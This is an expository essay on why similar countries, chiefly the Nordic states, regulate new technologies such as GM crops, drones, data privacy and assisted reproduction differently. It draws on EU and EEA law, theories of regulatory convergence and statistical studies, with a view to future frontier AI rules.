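# Why similar countries regulate the same new technology differently, and what this implies for AI safety rules

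## The countries, the technologies and four ways in which rules can differ

Very similar countries often regulate the same new technology differently. Public support for genetically modified (GM) food, for example, was about equally low in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden by 2010. *Scandinavian perspectives on plant gene technology* (Eriksson, Brinch-Pedersen and colleagues, 2018) reports that Finland nevertheless voted for every GM food and feed product that came before the EU's standing committee between 2003 and 2015. By contrast, Norway, which is outside the EU, kept a law that lets its government refuse a GM product on ethical grounds even if the product is safe.

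Regulatory divergence is a difference between jurisdictions in whether a rule exists, what it contains, when it takes effect or how authorities apply it. Rules converge when these differences shrink over time and fragment when they grow. Divergence among the Nordic countries is a puzzle because the usual explanations, such as one country being poor or undemocratic, can't account for a gap between Danish and Swedish law. Some smaller difference must be the cause, and there are a limited number of candidates.

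The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and several of their allies are deciding how to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and no single body of law binds them all. Forecasting whether their rules will end up alike requires knowing why similar countries have regulated earlier technologies differently.

Most of the evidence comes from five earlier cases, which differ in how much law the countries shared. In assisted reproduction and embryo research, each country was free to choose its own rules. GM crops came under a shared EU framework that left room for national decisions. Drones began under national rules and then moved to a shared EU law. Automated driving rests on international road traffic treaties, and data protection on the same EU text in every country. If binding shared law were enough to make rules alike, data protection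 should show hardly any differences.

### What the four countries share, and where they part

Stie and Trondal (2020) note in *Rediscovering Nordic Cooperation* that observers often credit the Nordic region with a common political, economic and administrative model, a strong welfare state and a style of government that relies on trust. Legal cooperation in the region is older than any of the technologies. Nordic jurists drafted contract law together, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway passed closely matching Contracts Acts between 1915 and 1918, followed by Finland in 1929. All four countries are rich, historically Lutheran and now mostly secular, and most people in each tell pollsters that other people can generally be trusted.

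The Nordic countries have a habit of acting alike, but very little obliges them to, because their formal joint institutions are weak. The Nordic Council brings together members of the national parliaments and the Nordic Council of Ministers brings together governments, but neither can impose a common policy on a reluctant member. Cooperation mostly happens between officials instead. Agencies in the same field swap advice, warn one another about forthcoming EU directives and often agree on a shared position before a meeting in Brussels.

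The Inglehart–Welzel map, a common measure of cultural similarity, uses answers from the World Values Survey to place each country on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Brommesson's *Nordic variation of Christian democracy* uses the map to show how unusual the Nordic region is. Denmark, Norway and Sweden sit together in the most secular and individualist corner, and Finland is close by.

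The map averages the answers of a whole population, so it doesn't show who holds power. The Nordic Christian Democratic parties, Brommesson's subject, differ widely in strength. The Norwegian party won 13.7 percent of the vote in 1997, and its candidate, Kjell Magne Bondevik, became prime minister. The Swedish party reached 11.8 percent a year later. The Finnish party has stayed at around 4 percent, and the Danish party fell below the 2 percent threshold for seats in 2005 and had not passed it again at an election by the time Brommesson wrote. Denmark and Norway are neighbours on the map, yet Norwegian governments have at times needed the votes of a party with firm views on embryos and family life, while Danish governments mostly have not. General values are also a poor guide to opinion on a particular technology. Finland was close to its neighbours on the map but far keener on GM food in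 the late 1990s.

The countries also differ in their EU membership. Denmark joined in 1973, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, and Norway never did. Their economies differ too. *Nordic Investment Screening Law 1906–2024* (Rajavuori, 2024) contrasts Denmark's early ties to European consumer markets with Finland's reliance on raw materials, and notes that oil and gas changed Norway. Sweden has large car and truck makers, which Norway lacks. Any of these factors could make a country's rules more or less like those of its peers, and a factor that does so is a driver.

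### Existence, content, timing and application

People who disagree about whether two countries' rules have diverged are often looking at different layers of the law.

The simplest layer is existence, meaning whether the country has a rule for the technology at all. This can be hard to determine, because an old law sometimes covers a new invention before any parliament has discussed it. A traffic code that requires every vehicle to have a driver, for example, is in effect a rule on driverless cars. Because of such inherited law, two countries can have opposite rules even if neither has acted on the technology.

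Content is what the rule permits, forbids or demands. Timing is the date the rule first becomes binding. Application is how ministries, agencies and courts put it into practice, including how many permits they grant, how long applicants wait and whom they fine.

The parliaments of two invented countries, Arland and Belland, each pass a law on the small robots that deliver parcels along pavements. The two texts are identical and allow a robot to use the pavement if the authority in charge finds it safe. Arland's law takes effect in January 2024 and Belland's in July 2025. In the first year of each law, Arland's authority approves 45 of 50 applications. Belland's approves 5 of 50, because its officials do not consider a robot safe unless a person walks behind it.

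The two countries' rules are the same in existence and content. They differed in timing for eighteen months, until Belland's law took effect. They still differ widely in application, and nothing in either statute will change that. A scholar who compared only the statutes would report convergence, and a robot company would strongly disagree. Differences in application are also the easiest to miss, because finding them takes data on decisions as well as the text of the law.

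### What EU law fixes and what it leaves open

EU law comes in two main forms, which act on the layers differently. According to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*, a regulation is binding in its entirety on every member state and applies directly, without a national law to bring it in. A directive sets goals that member states must reach but lets each choose how. Each state must then write the goals into its own law, generally within two years, and the Commission can start legal proceedings against a state that fails to.

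A regulation therefore settles the existence, content and timing of rules for the whole EU on the points it covers, so members can differ mainly in application. Under a directive, national versions can also differ in wording, take effect at different times and go further than the directive does. For example, the EU directive on the contained use of GM organisms covers only microorganisms, but Finland and Sweden both chose to cover GM plants as well, as Eriksson and colleagues describe. Convergence that comes from binding common law, whether through a regulation or a directive, is called harmonisation.

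Norway takes a third route, through the European Economic Area (EEA), an agreement in force since 1994 that extends the EU's internal market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In exchange, the three countries keep adopting the EU law that governs that market. The Norwegian Government, in *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*, presents this as the condition for Norwegian companies to compete on the same terms as companies from EU members.

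The three countries belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose *How EU law becomes EEA law* describes the process in five stages.

1. While the EU is still drafting a law, experts from the three countries sit in on expert groups and submit comments. They have no vote.
2. Once the EU has adopted the law, the three countries agree on a draft decision to take it into the EEA Agreement. The draft may contain adaptations, which are changes that fit the law to their situation.
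3. The European Commission reviews the draft. If the adaptations are substantial, the governments of the EU members must also give their consent through the Council.
4. A Joint Committee of both sides, which meets about eight times a year, adopts the decision.
5. The decision normally takes effect the next day, unless it requires a change to national law. In that case the national parliaments have to approve it first.

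EU regulations and directives remain distinct under the EEA Agreement. Article 7 requires each country to make a regulation part of its national law "as such", but lets it choose the form and method of implementing a directive.

EU rules therefore take effect later in Norway, sometimes much later. The EU's 2003 regulation on GM food and feed was still not part of the EEA Agreement in 2017. Adaptations can also create lasting differences in content. Haugen, in *Genetic Technology and Food Security*, traces Norway's freedom to apply its own GM law to a clause in the agreement's environmental annex. Norway uses that freedom in section 10 of the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Gene Technology Act* (1993). A product approved in another EEA state needs no new approval in Norway, but the authorities may still ban or limit it if it conflicts with the Act's purpose, which covers ethics,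 social acceptability and sustainable development as well as health and the environment.

### Comparing the most similar

A most-similar comparison takes cases that are alike in most respects but have different outcomes, and looks for the cause among the few things that set them apart. John Stuart Mill called this logic the method of difference in *A System of Logic* (1843). Arland and Belland are again the example, and the question this time is why one country's authority approves robots and the other's refuses them.

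| | Arland | Belland | Could it explain the gap by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the robot law | Same as Belland | Same as Arland | No |
| Income per head | High | High | No |
| Public support for delivery robots | 35% | 34% | No |
| Domestic robot maker | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Authority in charge | Transport agency | Police | Possibly |
| Outcome: applications approved | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | |

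Three candidate explanations drop out, leaving the robot maker and the transport agency. Two countries aren't enough to separate the two, because they always appear together. A third country, Corland, has no robot maker, but it has put its transport agency in charge and approves 44 of 50 applications. The choice of authority therefore looks like the better explanation.

This is still not proof. Arland's robot maker may have lobbied to keep the police out, in which case industry was responsible for the choice of authority there, even if Corland chose its authority for other reasons. The rows marked "No" also need caution, because a feature that both countries share cannot explain the gap by itself but can help make it possible. The choice of authority matters so much only because both countries have the same vaguely worded law, which leaves each authority free to decide what "safe" means.

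The small number of cases is a bigger problem in real comparisons. There are only four Nordic countries of any size, and they differ in many ways. Suppose two of them have a strict rule and two do not, and a researcher checks twenty yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the rule. If a coin toss decided each feature in each country, each feature would have sixteen possible patterns across the four countries. Two of the sixteen would match the strict–lenient split perfectly, so each feature would have a one in eight chance of matching. On average, two or three of the twenty irrelevant features would look like the cause by chance. Real features are not random in this way, so the figure is only a rough guide, but a neat match across four countries is still weak evidence. Documents that show why a parliament or an agency acted can be much more useful for telling a cause from a coincidence.

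The countries also copy one another, and the networks of officials that Stie and Trondal describe exist partly for this purpose. If a Norwegian agency adopts a Danish rule after a few meetings, the two countries are closer to one case than two. Copying can make rules alike even where every underlying condition differs. It can also make them differ, when one government waits to see how its neighbour's law works out.

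The cases attract attention because the countries differed. Subjects on which all four countries passed much the same rule at much the same time seldom get a comparative study. The cases can therefore help explain what causes similar countries to diverge, but showing how often they diverge would require a sample chosen without first looking at the outcomes.

Which country looks unusual also depends on the date of the comparison. Rajavuori studies investment screening, a government's power to review and block foreign takeovers of domestic companies. Norway and Sweden adopted general screening laws in the 1910s and Finland did in the 1930s, but Denmark did not. Most of these controls were removed as European integration advanced from the 1980s, and in the 2000s Finland was the only one of the four that still screened across all sectors. Between 2018 and 2023 all four adopted new laws or updated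 old ones. Denmark would therefore have looked like the exception in 1970 and Finland in 2005, while a researcher comparing the four in 2023 might not have seen one.

### The record that closes each case

To guard against this, each case ends with a short record in the same form: the layers that differed, how long the difference lasted, what ended it if anything did, and which driver the evidence supports. A driver needs more than a matching pattern to earn its place there. It has to have been present before the rules parted, and there should be some trace of it in the decision itself, such as a parliamentary report, a vote or an agency's stated reasons. For investment screening the record would look like this:

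- Layers: existence above all. Timing differed too, since Finland adopted its first general law some twenty years after Norway and Sweden.
- Duration: about a century, although the odd one out changed along the way.
- What ended it: all four governments legislated within about five years, at a time when governments in many countries had begun to see foreign takeovers as a security risk.
- Driver: open. A shared outside worry fits the recent convergence. For the earlier differences Rajavuori offers no tested explanation, having judged a complete history of the political and economic causes "a too formidable task" in view of how much the four economies differed.

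## What theory predicts and what large statistical studies found

Chance alone can make an explanation appear to fit four countries, so it helps to choose the possible explanations, and decide what evidence would rule out each one, before examining the cases. Scholars of regulation repeatedly cite six. Five can make countries' rules either more different or more alike, depending on whether the countries share the feature. The sixth, binding law that the countries share, should only make their rules more alike.

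### Six candidate drivers

Economic interests influence regulation through lobbying. Companies that hope to sell a technology ask for permissive rules, and the farmers, firms or professions it threatens ask for restrictions. A country with a large domestic industry should therefore be more permissive, and its rules should loosen as the industry grows. Cases where a country restricts what its own exporters make, or is permissive despite having nothing to sell, are evidence against this explanation. Martino, Nabilou and Pacces, introducing their book *Comparative Financial Regulation* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, report that trade associations also push for common rules across countries because differences make cross-border deals more expensive.

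Party systems and coalitions matter because Nordic governments often lack a majority of their own. A small party can then trade its votes for a concession on the issue its supporters care about most. For a religious party, that issue may well be embryo research, but it is unlikely to be drones. If such a trade produced a strict rule, the rule should have appeared while the government needed the party's votes. If every party supported the rule, that suggests another cause.

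Inherited laws and courts affect how a country regulates a new technology before any debate begins. Changing an old statute takes a majority, time and a minister who cares, while keeping it requires no action. If this explanation is right, countries should differ from the day the technology arrives, in ways that follow the wording of their older laws. It fails if two countries with the same old statute regulate the technology differently from the start, or if a government rewrites its law within months of the first inquiry. There is some support from finance, where Martino and his co-editors count national contract and property law among the main obstacles to common rules.

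Advisory and regulatory bodies shape the question that politicians answer. A committee of doctors is likely to treat embryo research as a matter of medical benefit, while one that includes theologians will probably consider more than that. Agencies' habits, staffing and budgets also matter. If so, we would expect governments to follow the advice they receive, even when it is unwelcome. But ministers choose the members, so a committee's report may only repeat what the minister already wanted.

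Public opinion is what people currently tell pollsters. Political culture is the set of habits by which a country makes public decisions, and it changes more slowly. If opinion drives the rules, stricter rules should go with greater public concern, and opinion should change before the rules do. The Nordic countries seem to count against this idea, because they regulated GM food differently even though their publics were about equally sceptical. If culture drives the rules, a country should regulate quite different technologies in a recognisably similar way.

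If a binding law shared by several countries makes their rules more alike, the differences should shrink after the law takes effect, and only on the points it covers. Convergence that comes before the law, or that is just as strong on subjects it doesn't cover, must have some other cause.

Most of these explanations also appear in Brookings' *The anatomy of technology regulation*, which compares Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, five English-speaking democracies that share intelligence but set technology policy separately. It attributes their differences to legal limits, political division, weak capacity to enforce and a set of incentives. One incentive not listed above is that policy-makers favour measures that strengthen their own position. That is probably true everywhere, so it is a poor explanation of why countries differ.

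### What national culture leaves unexplained

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, makes the fullest case that culture explains these differences in *Designs on Nature* (2005). She defines political culture as the regular ways a society makes decisions that bind all its members, including unwritten habits. In *Civic Epistemologies*, she identifies one part of political culture as the ways a public expects the state to produce, test and use expert knowledge.

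Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) compares how the United States, Britain and Germany regulate abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and GM crops. American fertility clinics largely decide for themselves which embryo tests to offer, and courts settle disputes afterwards. In 1990 Britain created a single authority to license every clinic, and it leaves hard cases to experts. The same year, Germany passed a law that bans surrogacy and the creation of more embryos than the doctor will implant, with a maximum of three. Jasanoff finds similar national differences in the regulation of GM crops. The White House decided in 1986 that existing product laws were enough, British regulators came to examine each crop separately, and the German parliament passed a strict law in 2004 with a national register of GM fields.

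These habits concern how a country decides more than what it decides. Jasanoff's theory is hard to refute because it doesn't predict which way a given rule will go. It fits Britain, which had Europe's most permissive policy on embryo research but was the most reluctant of the three to grow GM crops. President George W. Bush went against the American habit of letting innovation run when he restricted federal money for stem cell research in 2001. Jasanoff explains this by Bush's need to hold an electoral coalition together, which is the party driver. A lasting culture also can't by itself explain why British opinion turned suddenly against GM food after 1996, when the government admitted that mad cow disease could infect people.

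In The Regulatory Review, the Berkeley political scientist David Vogel summarizes his book *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He writes that between 1960 and 1990, American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than European ones, including those on pesticides, car exhaust, new drugs and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. From about 1990 the EU became stricter, on issues including hormones in beef, GM crops and chemicals. Vogel gives three reasons. Alarms about particular risks became louder and more frequent in Europe than in America. American policy-makers split along party lines, while European policy-makers on both the right and the left kept supporting strict standards. American law also came to demand firmer evidence of risk before the government acts, whereas Europe adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a technology while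 its dangers are still uncertain.

Vogel's account combines public opinion, party politics and legal procedure. With only two jurisdictions to compare, and all three factors changing at roughly the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed. The reversal does rule out a fixed American or European attitude to risk.

Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin held the country constant by studying nine British systems for controlling risks in *The Government of Risk* (2001). The risks, listed in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), include dangerous dogs, radon gas, pesticide residues and released sex offenders. The nine systems differ, so national culture alone can't explain them. Their summary in the magazine Risk&Regulation (2001) contrasts pesticides in drinking water, which the government held to extremely low levels, with radon, for which it recommended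 limits that could allow 2,000 lung cancer deaths a year.

One explanation is that governments step in where individuals would find it hard or expensive to learn about a risk or avoid it, but this accounts for only some of the variety in regulation. Public opinion mostly influenced how standards were set, while organised groups influenced what happened afterwards. The transport lobby, for instance, won a delay of several years in applying European air quality rules. The government left strict European limits on pesticides in water unenforced in England and Wales for years to avoid the cost. Police officers enforced the Dangerous Dogs Act for a short time, then went back to overlooking a dog's first bite. The causes that shape a rule's text can evidently differ from those that shape its application, so a case study has to look for each separately.

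### Three routes to convergence

*Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) distinguishes three international routes by which countries' rules can become alike: harmonisation, communication between governments, and regulatory competition.

Harmonisation works through legal obligation. A treaty usually affects a country's rules once, when the country joins and must comply, whereas the EU keeps passing new laws that its members must follow. Most EU environmental law sets only a minimum standard, so members may be stricter, as Germany was when it set tighter limits on large combustion plants than the directive required. Car exhaust is an exception, because the EU has set a single standard for it since 1989.

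Communication between governments can spread policies without any duty to adopt them. Officials compare notes and copy foreign policies, sometimes because those policies worked and sometimes because their government doesn't want to look backward. This spread through copying or learning is called policy diffusion. Limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water spread without any binding common standard, and Hungary took over Germany's. Copying isn't always a free choice, however. *Introduction. A New Field* (Bignami, 2016) argues that legal scholars have neglected power as a cause. A country deciding whether to restrict parabens, a group of preservatives in cosmetics, may follow the permissive American model to attract American investment, or the strict European one to keep its companies' access to the EU market.

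Regulatory competition works through trade. Suppose that Arland, one of the invented countries from the delivery robot example, makes its steelworks fit filters that add 20 euros to the price of a tonne, and Belland doesn't. Buyers see no difference between the two countries' steel, so Arland's mills lose orders, their owners complain, and the government drops the requirement. Belland may then loosen another rule to regain its advantage. If this continues until neither country has any rules left to loosen, they have converged through a race to the bottom.

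That logic applies to rules on how a factory makes something. Rules on the product itself can have the opposite effect, which Vogel named the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). When California tightened its exhaust limits, every manufacturer that wanted to sell cars there had to meet them, wherever its factories were, and most other American states soon followed. A firm that has already paid to meet the strict standard also has a reason to support the same standard at home, where it would burden competitors that don't yet meet it.

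Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended this idea to the world and called the result the Brussels effect. It has two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because one set of rules is cheaper than several. In the de jure form, foreign governments copy the EU's rules, sometimes after lobbying by companies that already comply. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions, all of which must hold:

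1. The jurisdiction has a consumer market so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
2. It has institutions able to write and enforce rules.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules aim at something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave, so finance is a poor field for the effect.
5. Companies can't split their product or conduct by market, or find it not worth doing. The obstacle may be technical, legal or a matter of cost. Two global firms can't merge in one country and stay separate in another, for example.

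The theory of the California effect already included market size and economies of scale. Bradford adds the capacity to regulate and a regulatory target that can't move to another jurisdiction, and gives more reasons why a company might sell one version of its product everywhere.

Daniel Drezner, an American scholar of international politics, argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the governments with the largest internal markets, in practice the United States and the EU, decide whether the world gets common standards. Other countries mostly follow when the two agree, but when they disagree, rival standards appear and each power recruits followers. Bradford disputes this last point, arguing that where her five conditions hold, rival standards never take shape and the stricter regulator's rules prevail, whatever the other government thinks.

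Much of the disagreement concerns the fifth condition. The EU has long banned beef from hormone-treated cattle, but American ranchers still use hormones because they can keep the meat for the two markets separate. Drezner's forecast fits that case well. Bradford's should be more accurate for products sold in a single version worldwide, so any forecast about AI rules will depend partly on whether AI models are such products.

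### Forty policies in 24 countries

Holzinger and colleagues tested the three routes statistically. Their data cover forty environmental policies, from lead in petrol to the labelling of green products, in 24 industrialised countries in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. The sample includes the four Nordic countries, eleven other EU members, Switzerland, five formerly communist states, the United States, Mexico and Japan. Experts in each country filled in a questionnaire on what was in force.

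Researchers often measure convergence with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a set of values divided by their average. A few outliers can distort it. Most countries' carbon monoxide limits for cars moved closer together throughout 1980 to 2000, but because of a few outliers the coefficient rose from 0.30 in 1980 to 1.03 in 1990 and then fell to 0.27 in 2000, which looks like a sharp divergence followed by a sharp convergence.

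The researchers therefore compared countries two at a time, which gives 276 pairs. A pair could earn up to 89 points: 40 for having the same policies, 28 for using the same kind of instrument, such as an emission limit or a tax, and 21 for how close the numerical limits were. A pair's similarity is the share of the 89 points it earned. Convergence is the rise in that share over a decade, leaving out items on which the pair already matched completely.

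Average similarity rose from 4 percent in 1970 to 14, then 29, then 56 percent in 2000. The researchers then estimated how much more a pair of countries converged if, for example, both were in the EU, holding the other routes and domestic conditions constant. The table gives results from the model with all the variables. Except for EU membership, which a pair either shares or doesn't, each figure is the coefficient multiplied by one standard deviation, so it shows the difference in convergence associated with a score one standard deviation higher on that measure.

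| Route | What Holzinger and colleagues measured | Extra convergence per decade, in percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation | Both countries in the EU | 3.0 | Weakly |
| Harmonisation | Joining the same international bodies, weighted by how binding their rules are | 4.0 | Yes |
| Communication | Shared membership of international bodies, weighted by contact and length | 3.6 | Yes |
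| Competition | Trade between the two countries | 1.1 | No |
| Competition | Openness of both economies | 0.4 | No |
| Domestic | Cultural similarity (language, religion, geography) | 0.9 | Weakly |

"Weakly" here means that chance alone would produce an estimate this large 5–10% of the time. Countries in the same organisations converged more, but countries that merely traded a lot with each other did not. Standards became stricter over the thirty years, so there was no race to the bottom. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) extended the data to 2005 and found a race to the top, with governments seeking international agreements when competition threatened. So competition may still matter, by giving governments a reason to harmonise.

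By 2000, the average pair of countries matched on 65 percent of policies but only 33 percent of numerical limits. Communication between countries was associated with convergence on whether they had a policy, but not on the numerical limits, where the estimate was slightly negative. EU membership was associated with convergence on both. Apparently, governments copy the idea of a rule more readily than its details, and it takes binding law to bring the details closer together.

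The evidence separates harmonisation from communication less clearly than the table suggests. Harmonisation should matter only for policies with a binding international standard. EU membership fits this prediction, as it was associated with an extra 7.7 points of convergence on binding policies and no detectable gain on the rest. Joining other international bodies does not fit, because it was associated with convergence on non-binding policies almost as strongly as on binding ones. The communication measure had no detectable effect on non-binding policies, where learning should have operated without harmonisation. Both measures come from lists of organisations that countries belong to, so the statistics may not be able to distinguish the effect of a legal duty from that of regular meetings.

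The study also treats two countries that both lack a policy as dissimilar, since there is nothing to compare. This matters a great deal for a new subject of regulation, because nearly every country starts without a rule. If two countries instead count as agreeing when both have a policy or both lack it, the published adoption rates imply that the average pair agreed on 84 percent of the forty policies in 1970, 73 percent in 1980, 67 percent in 1990 and 73 percent in 2000. Countries began alike, moved apart for about twenty years as the pioneers legislated and the rest waited, and moved closer only when the rest caught up.

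The Nordic countries went through the same cycle somewhat earlier. In 1970 Sweden had 14 of the 40 policies and Finland had 9, while Norway had 2 and Denmark had 1. By 2000 all four had between 35 and 39. The American figures fit Vogel's reversal: the United States had 13 policies in 1980, as many as Denmark, and 17 in 2000, the fewest in the sample. However, the list is somewhat biased towards Europe, because about half of its policies had become subject to EU harmonisation.

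### What happens to a directive on its way into national law

All these figures describe laws and programmes that governments adopted. Other researchers have studied how member states write EU law into national law and sometimes how workplaces apply it.

Gerda Falkner, Oliver Treib and their co-workers first studied 91 cases involving social policy directives in the fifteen countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. They tested the usual explanations, such as how far a directive departed from existing national law and how many political actors could block it. None worked well across all fifteen countries, so the researchers sorted the countries into three "worlds". In the world of law observance, where they placed Denmark, Finland and Sweden, governments generally comply even when a directive is unwelcome. In the world of domestic politics, they comply if it suits the parties and interest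 groups that matter at the time. In the world of neglect, ministries do nothing about a directive until somebody forces them to act.

*Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib, 2007) extended the comparison to four newer EU members from central and eastern Europe and looked at how they handled three directives on working time and equal treatment. These countries wrote the directives into law fairly well but did little to apply them. They resembled a few older members, so they did not form a separate eastern type.

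A label such as "law observance" describes a pattern more than it explains one, because it was derived from the same cases it classifies. It is still useful here because it puts the three Nordic EU members in the same group. If their versions of a directive differ, unwillingness to comply is therefore an unlikely reason.

Countries can also comply fully and still end up with different laws. Eva Thomann, a political scientist who studies how EU rules work in practice, calls it customisation when a state adds requirements to a common rule, tightens it or adapts it to local conditions. Thomann looks at both the number of added rules and how restrictive they are. Finland and Sweden, for example, customised the EU's rules on contained GM microorganisms by applying them to plants as well. A count of late or faulty transpositions would miss this, since neither country did anything wrong.

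Practice can also differ from the written law. Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016), in *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe*, begin by noting that statistical studies find the central and eastern European members quickest to write EU directives into national law, while detailed case studies find a gap between their law and what people do. Falkner (2010), in *Compliance with EU Social Policies in Old and New Member States*, finds serious problems almost everywhere in the EU once enforcement is counted as well. Holzinger and colleagues suspect that a government may adopt a strict environmental law for its reputation and then enforce it weakly to protect exports. Any race to the bottom would then take place in enforcement, which their data do not cover.

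### 172 privacy laws and one large exception

Data privacy laws show policy diffusion on the largest scale. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to a count that the Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf has kept for years (Greenleaf 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). That is an average of 3.3 new countries a year over 52 years, and the average since 2020 has been 5.4. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, count 28 fewer for about the same date. The gap shows how much the total depends on which laws one includes.

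The United States is the notable exception. It has no comprehensive federal privacy law, only what Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes as sectoral rules alongside state privacy laws. By July 2026, 24 states had passed a comprehensive law of their own, which fits Vogel's observation that American states tend to follow Europe when the federal government does not act. The spread of privacy laws is also evidence against the strongest reading of Drezner, since most of the world legislated without the two great powers agreeing. It is weaker evidence for Bradford than it appears, because a count of countries shows only that laws exist, not what they require, whether anyone enforces them or why governments wanted them. Sweden's 1973 law, for example, was not a response to EU rules.

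These 172 decisions were not all independent. The 27 EU members and their three EEA partners all apply the same data protection regulation, so thirty entries in the count share one origin. The statistician Francis Galton raised the same problem in 1888, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies. Galton asked how many of the societies had taken their customs from a common source.

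The same objection applies to the environmental study. Its 276 pairs over three decades make 828 observations, but they come from only 24 countries, and each country appears in 23 pairs. When Hungary copies Germany's limits on heavy metals, it moves closer to every country that already resembled Germany, so one decision changes many observations. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect the bias to be limited, partly because only 91 of the pairs consisted of two EU members even in 2000. Their statistical corrections deal with errors that persist over time or vary in size, but not errors that pairs share because they have a country in common. The results that the table marks as distinguishable from zero are therefore less certain than they appear.

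The study also treats Norway and Denmark as a pair without common EU membership, although Norway has adopted much EU environmental law through the EEA since 1994. It therefore counts some convergence caused by EU law as convergence without common membership. This problem runs in the opposite direction and probably makes the estimate for EU membership too low.

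## Assisted reproduction and embryo research, where each country was free to choose

Assisted reproduction is medical treatment that helps a woman become pregnant without sex. Doctors may place sperm in the womb (insemination) or fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb (in vitro fertilisation, or IVF). A country that permits IVF also has to decide whether clinics may test embryos before transfer and whether scientists may do research on the spare embryos that IVF often leaves.

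The Nordic countries made these decisions with almost no shared law. The EU sets safety standards for donated eggs and sperm but lets each member state decide who may receive them. The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (1997) bans creating embryos for research, but where national law permits research on other embryos, it requires only "adequate protection" for them. Walin uses three Nordic countries with very different embryo laws to show how much freedom that wording leaves.

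### What the five countries allow

The Nordic Committee on Bioethics has published overviews of biotechnology law since 2006. The 2014 overview, the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Legislation on biotechnology in the Nordic countries*, covers sixteen areas and describes the laws as markedly different from country to country. The table below gives the main rules in four of those areas, with the year of each law. Aneuploidy, in the last column, means that an embryo has the wrong number of chromosomes, which often prevents pregnancy or ends it early.

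| | Egg donation | Treatment of single women | Research on embryos | Genetic testing of embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1997, from IVF patients only; 2006, from other women too | Doctors barred from it in 1997; allowed in 2006 | Up to 14 days; stem cell research added in 2003 | For serious hereditary disease; for aneuploidy, only in research |
| Finland | No law until 2006, then allowed | Never barred; confirmed in 2006 | 1999, up to 14 days | Allowed, including for aneuploidy |
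| Iceland | 1996 | 2008 | 1996 for a few purposes; stem cell research added in 2008 | Allowed, including for aneuploidy |
| Norway | Ban until 2020 | Ban until 2020 | Ban until 2007 | 2007, for serious hereditary disease generally; ban for aneuploidy |
| Sweden | 2002 | Ban until 2016 | 1991, up to 14 days | 2006 Act, for serious hereditary disease; for aneuploidy, only in research |

No country is the strictest or the most permissive on every issue. Sweden legislated for embryo research sixteen years before Norway permitted any, but it allowed single women to have fertility treatment ten years after Denmark did. If each country's rules reflected a general attitude to reproductive medicine, the countries would rank more consistently from one issue to the next.

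Whether a country allows cloning for research can depend on how its law defines an embryo. In somatic cell nuclear transfer, a scientist puts the nucleus of an ordinary body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, and the egg can then develop like an embryo. According to EuroStemCell's *Regulation of stem cell research in Sweden*, a 2005 Swedish Act allows this with an ethics committee's approval. Finland's Medical Research Act of 1999 defines an embryo as a group of cells "resulting from fertilisation". Nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation, so hPSCreg, a registry of human stem cell lines, lists the technique as allowed by default. Finland's position comes almost entirely from inherited law. The Norwegian Ministry of Health and Care Services' *Medical Use of Biotechnology*, updated in 2026, states that Norway prohibits even research on cell lines that come from cloned embryos.

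On surrogacy, by contrast, the Nordic countries' rules converged. In Ásgeirsson and Nordal (2015), *Reproductive Technology and Surrogacy*, Salla Silvola of the Finnish Ministry of Justice explains that Iceland banned IVF surrogacy by name in 1996 and Denmark followed a year later. Rules in Norway and Sweden on whose eggs a clinic could use had the same effect. Finland had no fertility law, so surrogacy was legal there by default, and there were about twenty arrangements, some for couples from Sweden, Norway and Denmark. Finland's 2006 Act ended this. By then all five countries had the same ban, although no treaty or EU law required it.

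### What happens in the clinics

Countries differed as much in how they applied their laws as in the laws themselves. Denmark's 1997 law barred doctors from treating lesbians and single women but did not mention midwives. Carbin, Harjunen and Kvist report in *(In)appropriate Mothers* that midwives could therefore keep inseminating both groups throughout the ten-year ban.

Sweden had the opposite problem. Single women gained a legal right to treatment in 2016, but five years later the only publicly funded clinic for much of southern Sweden had run out of donor sperm. The clinic was in Malmö, which is connected by bridge to Denmark, a sperm exporter. Patients in the region around Gothenburg faced waits of three to four years.

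The best comparison of embryo testing in practice is Hreinsson, Lundin and colleagues (2020), *Preimplantation genetic testing legislation and accessibility in the Nordic countries*. Finland and Iceland allowed clinics to offer testing for abnormal chromosome numbers (aneuploidy), Denmark and Sweden confined it to research, and Norway banned it. Yet Finland, which allowed it, and Norway, which banned it, had the lowest treatment numbers in the region. Permission evidently doesn't lead to treatment unless clinics have the capacity and patients can reach them. Norway's position had not changed by 2026, when its health ministry described embryo testing as an offer to couples at high risk of having a child with a serious hereditary disease.

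Hreinsson and colleagues recommend that the Nordic countries harmonise both law and access. At the conference that Ásgeirsson and Nordal summarise, the ethicist Guido Pennings instead favoured harmonising safety standards but otherwise keeping laws different, because countries can learn from one another's results and one country's mistake is easier to undo than a shared one.

### Whether parties divide over religion

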